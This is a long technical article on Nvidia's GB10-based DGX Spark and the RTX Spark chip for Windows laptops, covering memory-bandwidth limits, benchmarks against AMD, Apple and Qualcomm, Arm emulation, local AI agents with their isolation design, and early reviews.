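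| Model | Minimum data read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 16 bits | 14.5 GB | 18.9 | 15.5 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8 bits | 70 GB | 3.9 | 2.7 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4 bits | 35 GB | 7.8 | 4.4 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4 bits | 2.5 GB | 109 | 41–52 | 38–48% |

One reason for the gap is that memory rarely reaches its rated speed. Panigrahy and colleagues read counters in the GPU's cache every 10 milliseconds while a server ran Mistral 7B. During decoding, the GPU moved 226 GB/s, or 83% of the specified 273 GB/s. For each token, it read nearly the whole model plus the stored record of the prompt's 1,510 tokens. This record grows as a conversation gets longer, which lowers the maximum decoding speed.

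The nominally four-bit format in Ollama's test of the 70-billion-parameter model averages nearly five bits per parameter, so the GPU reads about 43 GB per token. That lowers the theoretical maximum speed to about 6.4 tokens a second, and the measured 4.4 is 69% of that.

For gpt-oss-120b, a larger share of the time goes to work that does not depend on bandwidth, such as choosing the experts, starting many small calculations and picking the next token. At the bandwidth ceiling, the dense 70-billion-parameter model takes 128 milliseconds per token and gpt-oss-120b takes 9. An extra 5 milliseconds would lengthen the dense model's time by 4% and gpt-oss-120b's by more than half. The 16-bit layers in gpt-oss-120b also add to the data the computer has to read.

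Better software can close part of the gap. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 versions of open models on ASUS machines with GB10. The dense models took 1.12 to 1.27 times the theoretical minimum time per token, or 79–89% of the maximum possible speed.

DGX Spark is comparatively strong in prefill, which depends more on arithmetic speed. In the Mistral test, the GPU processed all 1,510 prompt tokens in 0.4 seconds, reading the model only about 2.9 times and using about half as much bandwidth as during decoding. Ollama measured 1,169 prompt tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, a 10,000-token prompt would take about nine seconds.

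Users can also generate more tokens each time the chip reads the model from memory. LMSYS, whose members develop the model-serving program SGLang, raised Llama 3.1 8B's total output from 20.5 to 368 tokens a second by running 32 requests at once, though each request then received only about 11.5. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, made some models up to twice as fast.

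Bhimani and colleagues split every layer of a model between two DGX Sparks, which cut the time between tokens to 52–73% of what one machine needed. But switching from 16 bits to FP4 on a single machine helped more.

### Against AMD and Apple

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, also known as Strix Halo, is the closest competitor. Like GB10, it combines a CPU with a large GPU and has up to 128 GB of shared memory and a 256-bit memory connection. Tom's Hardware compared DGX Spark with a Corsair AI Workstation 300, which contains the AMD chip, by running language models in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program. The tests measured prompt processing and token generation separately at several context lengths. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

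DGX Spark processed prompts much faster, and its lead in generation was largest with long contexts. The two machines were closest on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, a dense model, as one would expect when similar memory connections limit speed. On every other model, DGX Spark led at every context length.

Tom's Hardware found larger differences in computation-heavy tasks. With the image generator Flux.2 Klein 9B, DGX Spark took just over 60 seconds per image and the AMD machine took four times as long. DGX Spark produced short 720p videos with LTX-2 in just over three minutes, while the AMD machine had errors that froze the program or crashed the desktop. The reviewer blamed AMD's ROCm software, which he considered less mature than CUDA.

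To compare efficiency, he measured the energy each machine used to generate 4,096 tokens with a gpt-oss model. The two used about the same amount with an empty context. At the longest contexts, the AMD machine took twice as long and used twice as much energy per token.

These results favor Nvidia, but its Founders Edition cost more. At the time of the review, AMD machines with 128 GB of memory and 4 terabytes of storage cost about $3,000, or $1,000 less. The reviewer pointed to the ASUS version of DGX Spark as a less expensive option, which sold for as little as $3,000 with 1 terabyte of storage. Someone who mainly wants to chat with a dense model would gain little from Nvidia's faster GPU.

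Tom's Hardware compared DGX Spark with Apple's Mac Studio only on specifications. With an M4 Max chip, the Mac Studio has 546 GB/s of bandwidth, twice as much as DGX Spark, which would raise the ceiling for the four-bit 70-billion-parameter model to about 16 tokens a second. With comparable memory and storage, it cost about $700 more than DGX Spark, and it cannot run CUDA. Higher bandwidth may not always make the Mac faster. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) reports 41 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b on DGX Spark and 34 on a Mac Studio, which fell to 6 in one test with a longer context. NVIDIA claimed an eightfold advantage over a MacBook Pro with the M4 Max in its own demonstration of video generation.

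How DGX Spark compares with a graphics card depends on whether the model fits in the card's memory. LMSYS ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 205 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 and at 49.7 on DGX Spark. But gpt-oss-120b is too large for the memory of an RTX 4080, which ran it at only 12 tokens a second because the CPU had to do most of the processing.

### Complaints and fixes

The programmer John Carmack, a former chief technology officer of the headset maker Oculus VR, made the best-known complaint less than two weeks after sales began. His machine seemed to draw no more than 100 W, although its power supply was rated at 240 W, and it delivered about half the performance he expected. He had also seen a report of spontaneous restarts. Nvidia had not responded publicly when Tom's Hardware published its article on the dispute, *AMD swoops in to help* (2025).

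Nvidia allots only 140 W of the computer's power budget to GB10 and the rest to the network adapter, storage and other parts, so the power figures are less serious than they seem. Tom's Hardware later measured about 160 W for the whole computer under a heavy GPU load.

Carmack's performance figure also depends on his conversion. He took one petaflop at FP4 with sparsity to equal 125 teraflops in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and Law (2025) reports that he got roughly 60. According to the Tom's Hardware review, peak speed also drops when the GPU adds up its results at higher precision, so the real limit for Carmack's test may have been well below 125. His measurement does not prove a fault, but it shows that the advertised petaflop is of little use to a buyer.

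Some owners have reported crashes, although LMSYS saw no overheating in its tests and Tom's Hardware recorded GPU temperatures of no more than 82 °C. In *DGX Spark (GB10) reproducibly hard powers-off under GPU load* (2026), an owner with the May 2026 update described about eight sudden shutdowns in 11 days. In the forum thread *GB10 is power limited after crash*, another owner reported that his GPU got stuck at 5 to 9 W until he unplugged the power supply for a while. A reply asked him to run Nvidia's diagnostic program and warned that he might have to return the machine. Some units therefore probably have defective hardware, though forum posts aren't enough to tell how many.

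Nvidia dealt with several other problems through updates:

- **Slow loading:** An early owner waited 100 seconds for gpt-oss-120b to load, against 22 on an AMD machine, as he wrote in *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*. With a newer Linux kernel, another user's loading time fell from 108 to 27 seconds, according to *Release notes for DGX Spark update?*.
- **Idle power:** The network adapter wasted electricity when nothing was connected to it. A January 2026 update lowered idle consumption from 37 W to 25 W in the test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark update cuts idle power by 32% or more*. A Dell machine with GB10 did not improve.
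- **Displays, memory and fans:** NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Release Notes* (2026) list better monitor support in January, clearer warnings when memory runs out in July, and in October a fix for fans that stopped responding on machines without a screen.

Nvidia and MediaTek can raise the limit on memory bandwidth only in hardware, by running the memory faster or widening its connection. Nvidia has worked around the limit with software, and at CES 2026 it reported that improvements to llama.cpp had made current models 35% faster on average.

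## RTX Spark: the same design for Windows PCs

RTX Spark brings the GB10 design to Windows laptops and small desktops. Nvidia and MediaTek changed little of the hardware. The move to Windows is the bigger step, because RTX Spark has an Arm CPU and developers wrote most Windows programs for Intel and AMD's x86 processors.

### From the first reports to the first sales

Nvidia had tried this market before. Its Tegra 3 chip powered Surface RT, Microsoft's Windows 8-era tablet, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026) calls that effort a flop. In 2016 Microsoft chose Qualcomm, an American maker of phone chips, as its partner for Arm PCs. For eight years no other company could ship an Arm chip in a Windows PC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark could caplitalize where Qualcomm's Arm-based efforts have not* (2026). Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, confirmed in January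 2024 that the exclusive deal would end that year.

The first reports that Nvidia was developing an Arm processor for Windows appeared in 2023. Over the next two years, rumors gave it a code name, N1X, and a launch date in the second half of 2025. When no chip appeared, reports blamed Microsoft's slow work on Windows for Arm and weak demand for laptops. *Nvidia's N1X chip matches Intel and AMD on paper* (2026), a summary from March, also mentions an unfinished Windows update. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Dell and Lenovo would introduce laptops with the chip in the first half of 2026. Both companies showed laptops near the end of that period, but these did not go on sale until October.

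Before the launch, Huang confirmed that GB10 and the rumored N1 chip were identical, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1*.

He presented RTX Spark in Taipei on June 1, 2026, though some accounts give the US date, May 31. Nvidia published no benchmarks, and ServeTheHome considered the event closer to a teaser than a technical briefing. At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September, Nvidia confirmed two versions of the chip and an October launch, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026). Reviewers, including Chiappetta (2026) in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, could publish their tests from October 15, and the first computers went on sale the next day.

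### Versions and specifications

The full RTX Spark has the same CPU and GPU cores as GB10, with a peak CPU clock of 4.1 GHz, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026). NVIDIA uses the name N1X for both this chip and a reduced version, so buyers have to check the number of cores. N1 is the rumored name of a smaller chip.

| | GB10 in DGX Spark | N1X, full | N1X, reduced | N1 (unconfirmed) |
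|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20 | 20 | 18 | 10 or 12 |
| GPU cores | 6,144 | 6,144 | 5,120 | 2,048 or 2,560 |
| Maximum memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 64 GB | 64 GB |
| Power | 140 W | 45–80 W in laptops, 140 W in desktops | 45–80 W | About 45 W or less |
| Type of machine | Small desktop | Laptop or small desktop | Laptop | Cheaper or slimmer PCs |

The N1 column combines HotHardware's account with *RTX Spark NVIDIA SoCs for Windows PCs are official* (2026). One official figure supports the rumored 2,560 GPU cores, which would be 42% of the full version's 6,144. Nvidia's roadmap includes a smaller Spark chip with 400 teraflops at FP4, or 40% of the full version's speed. The rumored N1's memory connection is also half as wide, so at the same memory speed it would have half the bandwidth and half the maximum speed at which a language model can generate text.

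The biggest confirmed change is the power limit, which is 45 to 80 W for the laptop chip, or roughly a third to a little over half of GB10's limit. This should slow prefill more than decoding. HotHardware expects short bursts of power draw well above the official range. *RTX Spark Features Altered Cortex-X925 Cores* (Sohail, 2026) gives 110 W for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, though that figure may cover more than the chip.

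RTX Spark has slightly faster memory than DGX Spark. MediaTek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark* lists a bandwidth of up to 300 GB/s, compared with 273 GB/s in DGX Spark. The higher bandwidth raises the decoding ceiling by about 10%, from 109 to 120 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b. Users in the Nvidia forum thread *DGX Spark vs RTX Spark* pointed to a report that two ASUS laptops have memory rated at 9,400 and 9,600 million transfers a second. The lower rating matches the speed that Nvidia listed for GB10 at Hot Chips but did not use in DGX Spark.

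The reduced version's 64 GB memory limit matters more to someone who wants to run large models. The gpt-oss-120b model is 65 GB, so it would not fit even if Windows used no memory.

A Windows PC also needs features that an AI developer's Linux machine doesn't. Nvidia lists support for DLSS 5 and G-SYNC, which matches a screen's refresh rate to the GPU's output. MediaTek supplies Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Tom's Hardware expected the consumer machines to omit DGX Spark's expensive network adapter.

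RTX Spark PCs also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small, low-power processor for AI tasks such as blurring the background in a video call. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) says the NPU qualifies them as Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category for computers with certain built-in AI features.

The NPU is the main reason to doubt that RTX Spark and GB10 are the same silicon. One forum user cited a hardware reviewer who thought the NPU would need extra circuits and therefore concluded that RTX Spark was a different chip. In June, ServeTheHome could not tell whether N1X was a new chip or a rebranded GB10. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* has since described the platform as GB10 with a special version of Windows on Arm, and Timm, in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, also traces its architecture to GB10. These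 reports and Huang's statement make a largely unchanged design very likely, though one of the two dies could still have been revised.

### The altered Arm cores and MediaTek's part

Geekerwan, a YouTube channel that tests chips, compared images of RTX Spark's silicon with those of MediaTek's phone processors. Sohail reports that it found RTX Spark's X925 cores to be smaller than those in the Dimensity 9400, a 2024 phone chip. Their power rails, the wiring that distributes electricity across a core, resemble those in the newer Dimensity 9500. Geekerwan suspects that the designers combined features of both chips to let the cores hold high clock speeds for longer. This matters more in a PC, which may have to compile software or render a video for an hour, than in a phone, which rarely runs at full speed for more than a few moments.

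The images support the physical differences, but Geekerwan inferred their purpose. The comparison was also only with phone chips. GB10 may well have the same altered cores, so the finding is little evidence of whether RTX Spark differs from it. Sohail credits Nvidia with the changes, but MediaTek more likely made them, since it designed the CPU die and both phone processors.

In its own launch release, MediaTek (2026) lists five contributions:

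- the CPU and its caches
- the integration of the parts into a small area, which it worked on with TSMC
- a memory controller of its own design for up to 128 GB
- power management, including separate chips that regulate the supply
- wireless connections

The list matches the division of work on GB10. MediaTek gives no measurements for its claims, such as the claim that its power supply "drastically" reduces consumption. In its release, Nvidia confirms only that MediaTek collaborated on the "custom CPU design". "Custom" must refer to the arrangement of the cores and the changes to their layout, since the core types are Arm's.

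MediaTek describes itself as a "technology provider" for Windows PCs. The chip carries Nvidia's brand, and Nvidia deals with the PC makers. Ben Bajarin, an analyst MediaTek quotes in the release, calls the project a calculated push beyond Chromebooks into a segment with much higher margins.

### How Windows on Arm runs x86 programs

A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions for one family of processors. An Arm CPU cannot execute x86 instructions, so a developer who wants full speed on RTX Spark has to compile an Arm version. Many have done so, and according to Microsoft, Blender, DaVinci Resolve, Photoshop, Premiere, Chrome and Firefox run natively.

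For everything else, Windows uses an emulator called Prism. It translates a block of x86 instructions into Arm instructions shortly before the CPU needs them and saves the result for reuse.

The translation takes time, mostly when a program starts or reaches code it has not run before. The translated code is also less efficient than a native version, partly because one x86 instruction may need several Arm instructions. The x86 rules about the order in which other cores see a core's changes to memory are stricter than Arm's, and an emulator may have to add instructions to enforce them unless the CPU has circuits that help. *Nvidia's N1X chip matches Intel and AMD on paper* reports that Qualcomm's Snapdragon X has dedicated hardware for x86 emulation, while the Cortex-X925 has no documented equivalent.

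RTX Spark's CPU has little extra speed to offset these losses. By the same account, Chips and Cheese found that GB10's X925 cores match current AMD and Intel cores in the SPEC benchmarks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* says that DGX Spark generally trails them in CPU tests. Even if the cores are equally fast, a translated program runs slower than it would on an x86 rival because of the translation.

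Emulation slows games less if the GPU is the bottleneck, because Nvidia's driver gives the GPU native instructions whether or not the game is emulated. Suppose the GPU needs 16 milliseconds to draw a frame, and the CPU needs 8 to prepare the next one. If emulation makes the CPU's work take 50% longer, the CPU needs 12 milliseconds and the game still runs at about 62 frames per second. In a game where the CPU needs 14 milliseconds, the same 50% increase raises that to 21, and the frame rate drops to about 48.

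An Nvidia representative made the same argument in PC Gamer's *Developers are creating Arm game ports, wholly Arm-native versions, and Prism-optimised updates*, saying that games limited by the GPU should run about as fast as on an RTX 5070 or better. He also said Nvidia had designed RTX Spark with Prism in mind. That claim is hard to check, and it seems at odds with the CPU's standard Arm core types and first appearance in a Linux machine. In PC Gamer's *Not just for AI agents, Nvidia's RTX Spark means Arm-powered laptops*, he conceded that performance depends heavily on the application. The RTX 5070 comparison is also optimistic on hardware grounds alone, since Android Authority's *NVIDIA RTX Spark explained* notes that RTX Spark has much less memory bandwidth and power.

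In one demonstration before the launch, a Gizmodo reporter used Microsoft's emulator to play the x86 version of *Pragmata* at around 60 frames per second without stuttering (*Nvidia's RTX Spark Laptops Are the Kick in the Ass Gaming PCs*). Nvidia had picked the game, and DLSS was raising the frame rate by having the GPU draw it at a lower resolution.

Some software does not work under Prism. HotHardware explains that kernel-mode drivers, which run inside the core of the operating system, need an Arm version because Windows cannot emulate them. This affects some older printers and audio devices, as well as the anti-cheat programs that many online games require. Two widely used anti-cheat programs, Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, now support Windows on Arm, and Riot Games has promised to bring *League of Legends* and *VALORANT* to the platform. Chiappetta still listed "some anti-cheat incompatibility"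 among the drawbacks just before the launch.

Compatibility has hurt Arm PCs before. Tom's Hardware tested Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme and found that AutoCAD was unsupported and that some emulated games crashed or displayed incorrectly. The original Snapdragon X laptops sold about 720,000 units in the third quarter of 2024, or 0.8% of PC shipments. Their main advantage was battery life, which Intel soon matched with a chip that ran every Windows program natively. Nvidia's appeal is instead its GPU and CUDA. x86 laptops with Nvidia graphics also offer both, but without such a large pool of shared memory.

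### What Microsoft changed in Windows

Microsoft tuned Prism for RTX Spark's CPU. It had already added support for AVX and AVX2 in 2025. These x86 instructions process several numbers at once, and some games and creative programs will not start without them.

Microsoft also changed how Windows distributes work among the chip's 20 cores, some of which are fast and others efficient. Its "workload profile scheduling" chooses cores according to the type of work, because heavy tasks take longer on efficient cores and trivial tasks waste battery on fast ones. Microsoft also added the Microsoft Power and Thermal Framework, which manages the chip's power and heat.

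The changes to memory matter most for AI. Windows limits how much of the shared memory the GPU can use. Microsoft raised that limit for machines with a lot of memory but did not publish the new value. If the limit were half the memory, the GPU in a 128 GB computer could use about 64 GB, which is too little to run gpt-oss-120b with a long conversation.

Windows also divides memory into pages, and the hardware has to look up where each page is. A 60 GB model takes up almost 15 million pages at the common size of 4 kilobytes, but fewer than 30,000 at 2 megabytes, so the processor spends less time on lookups with larger pages. Microsoft says it has made larger pages available in the memory that the CPU and GPU share. It has given no measurements of the gain from any of these changes.

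### What the companies mean by a PC for AI agents

Huang said at the launch that people had opened apps for forty years, but with RTX Spark "you ask — and the PC does the work". An agent, which is a language model connected to tools, does this work.

A user might ask an agent to find last year's invoices and add them up. The model, running on the laptop's GPU, outputs a request for a file search. The agent software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then outputs a request for the next action, such as opening a spreadsheet, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Each cycle makes the input longer, so agents need fast prefill and plenty of memory.

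NVIDIA promotes two open-source agents for these PCs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. It says their new Windows apps can carry out tasks in other applications, search local files by meaning, write code, and generate images and video. Many programs have no interface for agents, so the developer H Company has built software that lets a model view the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard.

Early users of local agents had to choose a model, compress it and set up a server program. By September, according to NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026), Hermes Agent could detect an Nvidia GPU under Windows and install a suitable model with one click. Nvidia also released PAIR, a free tool that sends an agent's separate requests to other idle PCs in the home. Each PC still needs enough memory for the whole model it runs, because PAIR does not split a model between PCs.

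The companies say that doing this on a laptop instead of in a data center lets users keep private files on the machine and avoid paying a fee per request. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used "unmetered intelligence" to mean the lack of per-request fees.

#### Isolation

An agent that can open files and run programs can also delete the wrong file, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Nvidia and Microsoft themselves say that the lack of a secure way to run agents on people's main PCs has held back their use. Their answer has two layers:

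- **Windows** provides identity, containment and policy controls. An identity lets the system distinguish an agent from the user, containment restricts what the agent can reach, and policies set the rules.
- **Nvidia OpenShell**, a program that runs the agent on top of these controls, lets the user define what the agent may do. It can also send some requests to a local model and others to the cloud according to the user's privacy settings, and disguise personal information in those that leave the machine.

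This design is sensible because the restrictions do not depend on the model behaving well, but the launch announcements include no results of attempts to break it. Containment also cannot prevent damage within the areas the user opens to the agent, such as ruined documents in a folder it is allowed to edit. OpenShell can also send work to cloud models, so such an agent is only partly local. How much stays on the PC depends on the settings and on how often the local model is good enough.

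#### The 120-billion-parameter claim

NVIDIA (2026) says RTX Spark can run language models with 120 billion parameters and a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of up to 1 million tokens. No outside test accompanied the claim at launch, but the model size is plausible. Android Authority puts gpt-oss-120b at around 80 GB and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at 83 GB. Either would leave roughly 45 GB on a PC with 128 GB of memory for Windows, other programs and the model's record of the text. The claim cannot apply to PCs with 64 GB or less.

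Reading the full million tokens would be slow. DGX Spark read prompts at 1,169 tokens a second in Ollama's test of gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, a million tokens would take more than 14 minutes, and the actual time would be longer because the work per token grows with the length of the text. A laptop also has less power available than DGX Spark. An agent can avoid part of the wait by keeping its record of earlier text and reading only what is new, so a context that builds up over a working day is more realistic than a million tokens pasted in at once.

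Several other launch claims come only from the vendors. The "1 petaflop" figure has the same weakness as GB10's. Microsoft bases its claim of "all-day battery life" on its own tests of unfinished machines. Nvidia promises that demanding games will run at more than 100 frames per second at 1440p, but with DLSS switched on. The promised doubling of speed in Photoshop and Premiere depends on new versions that Adobe planned to release starting in the autumn.

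### The first machines and the roadmap

Six manufacturers had RTX Spark computers ready for the October launch, according to Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week*, all for professional creators and developers. Acer and Gigabyte were to follow. The companies had announced these machines by September:

| Maker | Machines |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Surface Laptop Ultra |
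| ASUS | ProArt P14 and P16 laptops |
| Dell | XPS 16 Creator Edition laptop |
| HP | OmniBook X 14 and OmniBook Ultra 16 laptops |
| Lenovo | Yoga Pro 9n laptop and Yoga 9n 2-in-1 |
| MSI | Prestige N16 Flip AI+, a 2-in-1 laptop; a small desktop shown at Computex |
| Acer | Small desktop, shown as a concept |

The laptops have 14- to 16-inch screens, and the slimmest are 14 millimeters thick. They look much alike, with aluminum cases and OLED screens. ServeTheHome suspects that Nvidia is dictating the designs, as it did with DGX Spark. More variety may come later. CNBC reported plans for more than 30 laptops and 10 desktops over time, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia, Microsoft Launch RTX Spark PCs for AI Agents*.

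At Computex, Nvidia also showed a roadmap with two further generations of Spark chips, named after its upcoming data-center designs, Vera Rubin and Rosa Feynman. Each generation has a large and a small version. The Vera Rubin chips will use LPDDR6, a newer type of memory that should ease the bandwidth limit. ServeTheHome and HotHardware date the two generations to 2028 and 2030. Sohail expects the first new chips in 2027, and *RTX Spark NVIDIA SoCs for Windows PCs are official* describes a roadmap that ends in 2029, so the dates on the slide were evidently ambiguous.

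Nvidia had therefore shown its plans for later Spark chips almost three months before the August announcement, which added that MediaTek would remain involved.

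## What reviewers measured on RTX Spark laptops

RTX Spark laptops run AI models and render graphics very well for their size, but reviewers found their CPUs slower than Apple's. Sag's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Elevates Windows on Arm*, written for the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, gives the clearest comparison. He tested the chip against Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme and Apple's M5 Max, which powers high-end MacBook Pros. RTX Spark beat Qualcomm's chip in graphics and AI, but trailed the M5 Max in almost everything except processing prompts and running games.

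The table matches his comparison with Apple to the parts of RTX Spark that matter most for each task.

| Task | Against the M5 Max | Part of RTX Spark that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | Faster | Nvidia's GPU |
| Generating tokens | Slower | Memory connection on MediaTek's die |
| CPU work | Slower | Arm's CPU cores on MediaTek's die |
| Games | Faster | Nvidia's GPU and graphics software |

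### The machines

Most reviewers had the most expensive version. For *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, Barr (2026) spent more than a week with a Surface that had the 20-core chip and 128 GB of memory, on loan from Microsoft and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware and Windows Central also tested the Surface with the full chip. Timm used an ASUS ProArt P16, and Killian (2026) tested HP's larger model for *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*. Laptop makers choose the chip's power limit, so two laptops with the same chip may perform differently during long workloads.

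These results are a poor guide to the cheapest version, which has 17% fewer GPU cores than the full chip and should process prompts about 17% more slowly at the same clock speed. It also has far less memory. Sag gives 32 GB for the base configuration, while Barr gives 24 GB for the base Surface. Both are far too little for gpt-oss-120b.

Under its agreement with the companies, Windows Central could publish only the chip's performance results on October 15 and had to wait to report battery life, temperatures and other details of the laptop.

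### Local language models

Reviewers agree most about local AI. Tom's Hardware was impressed by it, Killian called it "outstanding", and Chiappetta listed "leading AI performance" among the chip's strengths. A month later, Hunt (2026) also praised the HP's local AI in *HP's OmniBook Ultra is one of the most impressive Windows laptops*. Timm liked the unified memory most.

RTX Spark's advantage over Apple is limited to reading the prompt. Its lower memory bandwidth slows it down when the model generates its answer. In July, *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (Kampman, 2026) found that an M4 Max generated tokens faster than both GB10, RTX Spark's sister chip, and AMD's Strix Halo.

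Which laptop feels faster therefore depends on the task. Suppose one laptop reads 2,000 tokens a second and generates 40, while another reads 1,000 and generates 80. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens of files and outputs a 200-token command takes 10 seconds on the first laptop and 12.5 on the second. A user who types a 500-token question and gets a 1,000-token answer waits about 25 seconds on the first and 13 on the second. RTX Spark laptops resemble the first one, so they suit agents and long documents better than ordinary chat.

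The hardware site StorageReview measured a small desktop with the chip, the ASUS ProArt GR1X, against other machines under $6,000. All of them ran Qwen3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports these results:

- With one user, a Corsair machine was fastest, at 19.8 tokens a second.
- With eight requests at once, the ASUS led with a total of 40.0 tokens a second. The Corsair and a 64 GB Dell with GB10 tied behind it.

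The ASUS generated no more than 19.8 tokens a second when serving one request, so serving eight together at least doubled its output. Each of the eight requests got about 5 tokens a second, roughly as fast as people read. This is useful for someone running several agents at once, but not for someone waiting for a single answer.

The ASUS also beat the Dell, although their chips are nearly the same. RTX Spark's memory is about 10% faster, which may account for some of the lead. A laptop would probably produce less in total than the ASUS, because handling many requests together puts more load on the GPU's arithmetic units and a desktop can give the chip up to 140 W.

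Extra memory does not speed up a model that already fits. StorageReview found that the 64 GB and 128 GB versions of Dell's GB10 machine performed equally until the smaller one ran out of its 58.8 GB of available memory. On RTX Spark, Windows also limits how much memory the GPU can use, but Sag notes that users can adjust the limit.

### Graphics, images and video

Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* says the GPU "broke my testing charts", and Chiappetta calls its performance "class-leading". But Barr found the M5 Max ahead in both raw GPU speed and CPU speed, which agrees with Sag's results.

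The choice of tests can explain much of this difference. Nvidia's GPU has an advantage in programs that use CUDA, ray tracing or DLSS, and many image and video generators were written for CUDA first. A test of plain computation gives less weight to that software. It may also favor Apple's higher bandwidth, because the GPU in RTX Spark shares its 300 GB/s with the CPU.

A video editor should therefore look for tests of the programs they use, because an overall GPU score could easily lead them to choose the wrong laptop.

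### CPU speed

Chiappetta found solid multi-core performance but low single-core scores. With 20 cores, RTX Spark does well at tasks that are easy to divide among them, such as compiling a large program. Opening an application or running a script on a web page often depends on one core, so the other 19 help little.

The scores look better or worse depending on the rival:

- **Apple:** Tom's Guide says Apple "wins the CPU war", and both Barr and Sag put the M5 Max ahead.
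- **Qualcomm:** In July, Notebookcheck compared a leaked result from a prototype Surface with its own database for Cinebench 2026, a test that renders a 3D scene. A Snapdragon X2 Elite was noticeably faster with one core and with all of them.
- **AMD and Intel:** The prototype was about level with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H in the same comparison. Results from another program in August were better still. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two variants of Nvidia's RTX Spark show up on Geekbench*, the 20-core version beat most x86 laptop chips in both single-core and multi-core tests.

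So the CPU is competitive with those in x86 laptops but slower than those in the best Arm laptops. Chiappetta's description of the single-core scores as "low" is consistent with the good Geekbench results if he was comparing the CPU with Apple's and Qualcomm's. The two reviews may also have used different tests.

Native benchmarks overstate the chip's speed on the many Windows programs that still need translation from x86. If RTX Spark were 10% faster than an Intel chip in a native test, and translation reduced its speed by 20%, it would run the translated program 12% slower than the Intel chip.

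The weakness is on MediaTek's die, but MediaTek is only partly responsible for it. Apple and Qualcomm design their own CPU cores, while MediaTek relied on an Arm design it had already used in its 2024 phone chip. The next Spark chip could improve a lot here just by using newer cores.

### Games and anti-cheat software

Reviewers disagree more about games. Tom's Hardware, which described its gaming results as first impressions, concluded that gaming was not the chip's strength. TechRadar's *After more than a week of living and breathing Nvidia’s RTX Spark* recommends it for people who want to play, create and write code on the move. Sag found the chip faster than the M5 Max in games.

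These verdicts differ partly because the reviewers applied different standards. A MacBook Pro is a weak rival for gaming, since studios release most PC games for Windows and x86. An x86 gaming laptop with an Nvidia GPU is much harder to beat, because it runs these games without translation and usually has more power available. TechRadar's review is also aimed at people who want a portable machine for several kinds of work and may accept somewhat lower frame rates.

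Translation is most noticeable while a game loads. Barr found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on x86 computers, on later launches as well as the first. Saved translations don't remove the delay, probably because the CPU also has to unpack game files and prepare graphics code, and translated instructions do this work less efficiently every time. Nvidia's GPU can do little to help with loading.

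If a game's anti-cheat software has no Arm version, the game may run well but the player can't join online matches, and faster hardware would not fix this. Windows Central reports that makers of anti-cheat programs were among the companies adapting products for RTX Spark. Even where an Arm version exists, a game's developer may still have to adopt it, so players may want to check each online game before they buy.

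### From the summer prototype to the finished laptop

In mid-June, a forum user called Fouquin said he had found a prototype Surface Laptop Ultra beside a road near Microsoft's headquarters. TechSpot reported that it had the full chip and that he tested it for several weeks.

Fouquin's results were poor. Tom's Hardware compared the graphics scores to those of a desktop RTX 3060 or 3060 Ti, cards from two generations earlier. Most games ran, but very sluggishly, with pauses of several seconds. The GPU's clock speed jumped up and down, and *Helldivers 2* crashed the whole system. Windows' "Balanced" power setting nearly always gave the best results, although a higher-performance setting should have been faster, which suggests that the power management was unfinished. Fouquin blamed that particular machine, not the chip.

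By October, Chiappetta was praising the GPU, and Barr's complaints were mostly about loading times, bugs and "other quirks". The tests differed, so they don't show exactly how large the improvement was, but drivers and firmware had evidently caused much of the prototype's trouble with graphics.

The CPU's position changed much less. The prototype in Notebookcheck's comparison was slower than the M5 Max, as were the finished laptops. Its power limits were 80 W for long loads and 95 W for short bursts, so a lack of power probably doesn't explain the gap. Future driver updates may well make games smoother, but they are unlikely to bring the CPU level with the M5 Max.

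### Battery life and speed away from the charger

Barr's Surface lasted a work day, and he listed its strong performance on battery power among its main advantages. Chiappetta called battery life "decent". Gaming drained the battery much faster. Hunt played a ray-traced game on Lenovo's Pro 9n laptop for *Ray tracing ate 10% of my battery every 10 minutes* (2026). At the rate in his title, a full charge would last 100 minutes.

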